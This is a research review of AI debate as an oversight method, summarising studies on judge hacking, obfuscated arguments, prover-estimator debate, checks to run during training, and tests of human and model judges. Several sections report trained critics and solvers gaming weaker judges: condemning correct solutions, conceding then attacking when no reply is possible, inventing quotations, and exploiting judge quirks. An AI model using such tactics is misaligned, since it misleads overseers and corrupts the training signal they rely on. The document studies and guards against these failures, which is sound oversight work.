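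All the results come from maths problems with a known final answer. The judge has to rule on that answer rather than the reasoning, which can make its job harder. Even if Bob finds a real mistake, the final answer could still be right, for example if another error cancels it out, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to be sure. This removes part of debate's intended benefit, which is to reduce a hard question to one small point that the judge can check.

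Questions of taste or values have no single correct answer for a judge to rely on, and Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge would find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. The judge and the solver are also both Gemini models with similar training, so a human judge, or a model from another family, might fail in different ways.

They next propose trying debate on such tasks and measuring the results with a stronger model that takes no part in training. The stronger model would stand in for the missing answer key. It would make mistakes too, but the solver would have had no chance to learn to exploit them during training.

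## Signs that training is rewarding misleading arguments

In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to attack correct solutions. A team that tracked only the solver's accuracy would have missed the judge's decline.

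### A better solver and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both solver and critic, and used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In the short version of the debate, the solver wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The long version added a reply from the solver and a final statement from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both versions. Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, and 100 steps cost roughly $250.

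Accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with the answer key. When the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B itself, the curves were too close to rank. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. Each curve comes from a single run, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only prompts, so even the ranking under the Llama judge is tentative.

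Meanwhile, in the long debates with the Llama judge, the judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key much less often after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the long debates, the critic first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer answer.

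Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares each solution with others for the same question. A critic that makes all of them look worse doesn't necessarily change which ones look best. Suppose half of the solutions to a question are right, and an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one 0. Wells and colleagues calculate the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward:

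| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average advantage of a right solution | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to bluff | 90% | 30% | +0.30 | 80% |
| Afterwards | 30% | 10% | +0.10 | 60% |

The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so the update still favours them. However, the signal is only a third as strong, and it would disappear if the judge rejected everything. Training could even make the solver worse if the critic's misleading arguments worked better against correct solutions than against wrong ones.

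### Why Google DeepMind's judge held up better

Kenton and colleagues point out that, before training began, the Qwen model was already nearly perfect at solving MATH problems and at judging solutions to them. They think Wells and colleagues therefore weakened it on purpose by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. The easy dataset and the cap are facts, but the motive is a guess, and neither study tests whether the dataset or the cap caused the judge hacking.

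An easy dataset could plausibly reward misleading arguments. If 90% of the solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most 10% of debates against a reliable judge, and has to mislead the judge to win more. If only 70% are right, there are three times as many real errors, so a critic can win more debates by learning to find them. The cap on reasoning could make this worse, since a critic with little room to check a solution may find it easier to bluff. Running the Qwen experiment again on harder problems, with and without the cap, would test both ideas.

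There is better evidence for limiting the critic, because Google DeepMind's critic dominated the game until it had a word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn (very roughly 500 words). This looser limit could explain the difference in results, but nobody has tried a strict one in their setup. The two experiments also used different judges, models and training algorithms.

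Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic speaks last and gains nothing by being honest. These rules can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Google DeepMind's main experiment also speaks last and gains by winning, yet the judge there stayed reliable. Speaking last may matter more when the judge is weak. Wells and colleagues suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the solver shows that an objection is baseless. They haven't tested either change, and acknowledge that preventing one trick may only lead to a subtler one.

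### Flaws that neither side can find

A careful judge could check a bluffing critic's claims. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A debater can defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a few errors, and neither debater knows where the errors are. They ran into this problem when people debated physics questions.

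Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and was chosen to be extremely hard to factor. An honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and argues as follows:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

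The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. A debater who could always tell which half was wrong could keep halving the range and soon find the factors. Bob won the earlier debate about counting primes this way, because he knew which half contained the error. Here the honest debater can only guess, and almost every small range he might pick contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's claim about it will be true.

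The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the honest debater's test must contain an error. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because checking the proof of the test is much easier than finding the factors. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no reliable way to tell them apart from honest ones.

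Checking a few steps of an argument doesn't help much. If an argument depends on 100 steps all being right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. A judge who looks at a single step would have to distinguish 99% from 100% to know whether to trust the conclusion. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about any step they reached was between about 96% and 100%.

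Obfuscation is a danger in training because it can develop without any intent to mislead. If the critic can't find the errors in long, tangled solutions, those solutions win more often, and the solver learns to write more of them.

### Asking the critic for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can judge.

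In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. Her argument needs both to be true, so these estimates leave it in serious doubt. To defend it, she would have to show that one of the probabilities is too low. But she knows no more than he does about where the factors are, so on average she gains nothing by challenging him. Their shared ignorance now hurts the debater with the false argument, whereas it helped her in the older game.

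Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can break her claim down in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, without using much more computation than she does. Stability therefore affects how many true claims Alice can get accepted, but not the protection against false ones.

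A drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose that every step of the 100-step argument is true and Bob gives each one 99%. Each of his numbers is off by only one point, too little for Alice to exploit, yet together they imply that her argument probably fails. She would need to find one that holds even if a few steps are wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a programmer submits a large change to some code, and the reviewer can't be sure that any single test proves the code works. The programmer can supply enough tests to show that it very probably works even if a few of them are uninformative.

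The first version of this proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one claim is given others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each claim's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

The theorem describes players who have already found good strategies. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, AAAI symposium, 2026) tested whether training finds such strategies, using the QuALITY reading questions. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The estimator trained on labels from stronger models, which judged whether each of the smaller claims was true. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and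 an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover trained by reinforcement learning.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a debate from the 3B model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about 50% even though it could read the passage.

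Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't automatically produce strategies that training can learn, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a result of small scale. Their experiment is too small to support the second claim. The 1B model trained for at most 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times. Its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The 8B version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

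Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. It does show that small models struggle with basic skills, such as breaking a claim into relevant parts and estimating how likely each part is to be true. They sensibly propose teaching these skills separately before the two players compete, and they don't consider their results a refutation of the theory.

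### Is it the judge or the gap?

Better rules may not be enough if the judge is easy to fool. It would help to know whether the danger depends on the judge's ability or on how far the model in training surpasses it. If only the gap matters, a judge that is safe today will become unsafe as the models it trains improve.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang tried to separate the two. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, in 12 combinations of model and judge. There was no critic, and the judges answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gap between judge and model is the judge's AUC minus the model's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds.

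After the first runs with the Qwen 1.5B and 7B judges, but before any with the Qwen 3B judge, Wang picked out two pairs of combinations in which the two explanations make different predictions:

| Model in training | Judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps until half fooled | Fooled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
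| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

"Fooled" here means the increase in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. The gap was not decisive. It is larger in the first row than in the second, and larger in the third than in the fourth, but in both pairs the combination with the larger gap was fooled sooner and more thoroughly, and the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool.

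Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69), while the correlation with the gap was weaker and could be due to chance. But Wang cannot formally separate the two explanations. With only two models in training, the gap is the judge's ability minus one of two constants, so the two measures mostly move together.

The study also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they train, the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well as the model did. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge sped up the hacking, but this lowered the judge's ability and changed the gap between judge and model at the same time, so either could explain the result.

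Size was a poor guide to a judge's robustness. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the 0.5B model ended up fooling the Qwen judge 37% of the time, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. It therefore makes sense to test candidate judges on the model's own right and wrong answers before training, instead of picking the largest. But a good score at the start doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay robust, since the Qwen 7B judge had the highest AUC of all and still came to accept about half of the wrong answers.

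### Checks to run during training

If the solver's reward rises while its accuracy stays flat or falls on a few hundred questions with known answers that were kept out of training, the solver is probably fooling the judge. In the experiments of Wells and colleagues, however, accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge, so evaluators also need to track separately how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A fall in the first rate suggests that the critic is misleading the judge, and a rise in the second suggests that the solver is.

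Small audits are noisy. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. An increase in accuracy can also be misleading. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, Wang's 1.5B model was 23 points more accurate when it sampled its answers at random, but only 3.5 points more accurate when it always chose the likeliest next token, and the smaller gain could be chance. Training had mostly made the model give its likeliest answers more consistently. Measuring accuracy both ways would reveal this. Auditing final answers can't catch a bad argument for a right answer. Questions with known answers may also be easier than the ones where obfuscation is a danger.

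**The model wins the same debates much less often when the judge comes from another model family.** This probably means it has learned the first judge's quirks. Arnesen and colleagues used this check to show that their debaters' skills carried over to a new judge better than their consultants' did. The check doesn't detect tricks that work on both judges.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts, using an answer format that left it little room to reason. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. Across three training runs, the average share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

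The check works better if the judge solves the problem before considering the model's answer. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution with the answer already in view, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This works only on problems that the judge can solve. On harder ones, where a team most needs a debate, the judge would also reject right answers.

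**A team can test the critic on solutions that are known to be right.** If the critic objects to all of them, its objecting is no evidence that a solution is wrong. The objection rate is easy to measure, but it is a weak warning sign on its own, because Google DeepMind's critic rarely conceded late in training and the judge coped. The important test is whether the critique lowers the judge's scores for wrong solutions more than for right ones. A team can check this by getting the judge's verdict with and without the critique. In longer debates, a concession should count only if it is the critic's final position. Otherwise a critic that agrees at first and attacks at the end, as the one trained by Wells and colleagues did, would look honest.

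Critiques that keep growing while their win rate climbs suggest that the judge is rewarding length, as happened to Google DeepMind before it set word limits. Critiques can also grow because their explanations become more complete, so it helps to pad some with filler and see whether the verdicts change. Stable length is weak evidence that the arguments are sound. In nearly all of Wang's combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the ones that didn't, and they were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip.

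Software can check whether every quotation a critic attributes to a solution appears in it, allowing for differences in how formulas are written. This would catch the invented quotations that Google DeepMind's critic used against its weakened judge. It would miss false paraphrases, invented calculations and real quotations taken out of context, and the critic may switch to one of these if a trainer penalises invented quotations.

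**A team can plant errors for the critic to find.** The other checks don't directly test for obfuscated arguments, which can be free of bluffs and false quotations. To test for them, the team can take long, correct solutions of different lengths, change one step in each so that the conclusion fails, and record how often the critic finds the change at each length. A steep decline would show the length at which the critic's objections stop being useful. But a planted error may be easier to find than one that emerges from training, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

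## Testing whether human and model judges decide better

A successful training run doesn't show that a judge can use the arguments. The solver trained by Wells and colleagues improved while its judge got worse. Arnesen and colleagues found that a judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters, but on only one kind of reading question. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge should therefore test it on the kind of question it will judge.

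### How to run the test

The test needs questions with known answers. A model writes one solution to each, and the judge rules on every solution in three conditions:

- with the solution alone
- with a one-sided argument for the solution (consultancy)
- with a debate about the solution

The solutions should stay the same across conditions, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from what else the judge reads.

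Including a condition where judges see only the solution can change the conclusion. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. That doesn't prove that debate helps, because a persuasive consultant can make a judge decide worse than they would with no argument.

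Plain accuracy can also mislead. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate. A common alternative is macro-F1, which uses the same four counts as the Matthews coefficient described earlier:

F1 for right solutions = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × TN ÷ (2 × TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. A judge that accepts every solution scores 0.756 on right ones and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

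The answer key needs checking too. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the answers that the key marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers later blamed the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs and the judge accepted them, which was scored as a mistake because the answer key was wrong.

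### Strong debaters with weaker judges

The results improved with better data and a different form of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

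One copy of the debater, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, works out whether to agree with it, and both the proposer and the judge can read the critic's reasons. The debaters then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge rules on the solution.

Neither these debaters nor those in the human study described below had self-debate training. Both studies show when a judge can use arguments, but not what that training would add.

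The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's scores are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong decisions, and the gain is the debate score minus the consultancy score.

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge, solution alone | Critic | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) |
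| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) |

Debate helped the three judges whose critic was clearly better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The other two critics had no useful advantage over their judges. For those two pairs, the study could have missed a gain from debate of less than about 0.03 to 0.05.

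Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, for example, the judge wrongly accepted a solution on 16.0% of problems after consultancy and 8.7% after debate, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%. This is encouraging for training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

### Did the judges check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must check the critic's claims, so a better critic alone is not enough. One programming problem required a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted any total at least as large as the number of nodes. When the judge saw only the program, it traced a few easy examples and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The judge then tried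 three nodes with a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure this more broadly, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did its own checking. The three judges that gained had checked in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

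These rates are less convincing than they look, because no human checked the reviewer's labels and a judge can write out a long derivation but still adopt the critic's conclusion. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. On programming problems, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers say that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, even though its prompt told it to verify the solution itself.

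The five pairs don't show how much checking matters. Every pair with a much better critic also had a judge that seemed to check, and the other two pairs had neither. A judge that just copied a better critic would improve too. Testing the same strong critic with judges that check more or less often would separate the two explanations.

### One critique was enough

The debates worked about as well without the two rounds of speeches. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions for the three pairs that gained. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' earlier finding that a second turn didn't help their judge. For the Gemini pair, the shorter version also cost about $0.13 per puzzle instead of $0.49. These results don't show whether rebuttals are useful during training, where they might discourage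 a critic from bluffing.

The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. On programming problems, the researchers gave the judge a second consultant with its own solution, and this didn't reliably help. The larger Qwen judge's score rose by 0.021, which could be chance, but the small Qwen judge's fell by 0.056.

The size of the gain depends on the judge and its prompt. When Qwen3.5-122B judged its own debates on programming, the gain over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033, because the stronger judge needed less help. Keeping the 35B judge but simplifying its prompt cut the gain to 0.073. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input, and the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. Elasky and colleagues treat 0.073 as the more reliable estimate for this pair, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that made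 consultancy look worse.

### Maths shows why the solution-alone test matters

The May paper had left out maths because an answer key checks only the final number, and a critic could approve a right number that rested on an unproved step. The researchers added competition maths in June, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
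| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Compared with consultancy, debate clearly helped the first two pairs, which brings the total to five of eight across all tasks. But consultancy lowered every judge's score here. Compared with the solution alone, debate improved only the larger Qwen judge, made no difference to gpt-oss, and made the small Qwen judge worse. Without the solution-alone condition, debate would have seemed to help gpt-oss on maths.

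### Two objections to the result

In the forum discussion of the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup isn't adversarial debate, because the critic chooses its side and can win by agreeing with a correct solution. The researcher called it a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that the game is not adversarial. They chose it to make a fair comparison with a consultant that also argues for its own answer. When the proposer and critic disagree, one is rewarded and the other penalised. When they agree, neither is rewarded, and both are penalised if they are wrong. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version. Until then, the result is limited as evidence about competitive debate. If a critic is free to agree, its disagreement alone gives the judge useful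 information, but a critic rewarded for winning may object to everything, as Google DeepMind's did late in training.

The same researcher worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges that accept and reject about equally often. When half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so it could score below debate for this reason alone.

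"Training Reasoning Models by Self-Debate" gives good evidence that the judges' bias towards accepting or rejecting solutions explains little of debate's gain over consultancy. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, random judges that accepted solutions as often as the real ones did would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the bias accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain. The paper also uses Youden's J, which adds the share of right solutions accepted to the share of wrong ones rejected and subtracts 1, so that any random judge scores 0 on average. Debate still did significantly better on this measure for all five pairs that had gained. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, from 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair on maths to 10.9 for Claude on logic.

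### People and models as judges

The judges so far were all language models used in place of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human participants and eight models.

They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

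Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides, and picked again. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, which was already carrying passengers in 1976, and the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. For comparison, other participants talked to a consultant that argued for one statement and answered their questions.

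| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. The debate group started below 50%, so random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy a little. But if the 23 people who switched had been a random sample of the group, only 13 or 14 would have switched to the right answer, and 19 did. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate, which is worrying in an overseer.

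The evidence comparing debate directly with consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues report the change within each group but no test of the difference between them. After the arguments, the groups differed by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also found that debate did better, beating consultancy by 10% overall with human judges.

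It is also uncertain whether people learned anything beyond the statement under debate. Carro and colleagues afterwards asked another 89 people about a different aspect of the same topic, and 58.4% chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so these people may have been guessing.

The models gave mixed results:

| Model judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
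|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The paper's title is a bit too strong, since one model did correct its judgments. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. All five models were still far more accurate than the human judges were after a debate.

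The small models tended to choose whichever argument came first. Llama chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Any test of a judge should present the arguments in both orders, because a preference for the first one could otherwise be mistaken for good or bad judgment.

To give the models more mistakes to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. When the assigned belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model follows conflicting instructions more than how it weighs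 evidence.

### What panels of judges changed

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had separately read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Voting helped little before people read a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate.

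Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, although their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. When one person discussed the debate with two language models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

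Larger panels didn't reliably help the models, and forcing them to agree reduced their accuracy. The researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, and in half of the panels they gave most members the false belief. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a copy in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7%. A panel of copies that talk before deciding is a small multi-agent debate, so it has the same tendency to conform.

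Mixed panels did better. When seven judges came from several models and had different personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and personas changed together, it isn't clear which helped. Separate votes from different models look like a sensible starting point for a team that wants a panel, although Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with mixed panels.

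### A check to run before training

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled examples before using debate, and not using it where there is no advantage. Suppose a team wants to train a solver and collects 200 of its solutions, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong. The judge rules on each solution alone, and the critic separately decides whether each one is right:

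| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solution alone | 108 of 120 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 70% |
| Critic | 108 of 120 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 85% |

The critic is 15 points better, mostly because it catches more wrong solutions. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the advantage is probably real. An advantage of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

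Next, the team measures how often the judge checks the critic's claims. It can read 50 of the judge's verdicts and count those in which the judge tests the claim itself, for example by running the critic's counterexample. Because a judge can appear to check while copying the critic, the team should also attach false objections to 50 correct solutions and see how often the judge still accepts them. Three pairs of models might then look like this:

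| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, solution alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Critic's accuracy | 85% | 72% | 85% |
| Verdicts in which the judge checks the claim | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| False objections that the judge sees through | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| What to do | Try a short training run | Find a better critic | Find a better judge |

Pair A should still go through the three-condition test, because its judge has to do better with a debate than with the solution alone. If the judge scores about 85% and makes almost exactly the same mistakes as the critic, it is probably copying the critic, and the team could get the same verdicts with less work by using the critic alone.

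Pair C might also score well in that test, since copying an accurate critic produces accurate verdicts. But rewarding the critic for winning would encourage it to object to correct solutions during training, and this judge would accept most of those objections. The critic's accuracy before training therefore can't make up for a judge that doesn't check, and the team should repeat the false-objection test as the critic changes.
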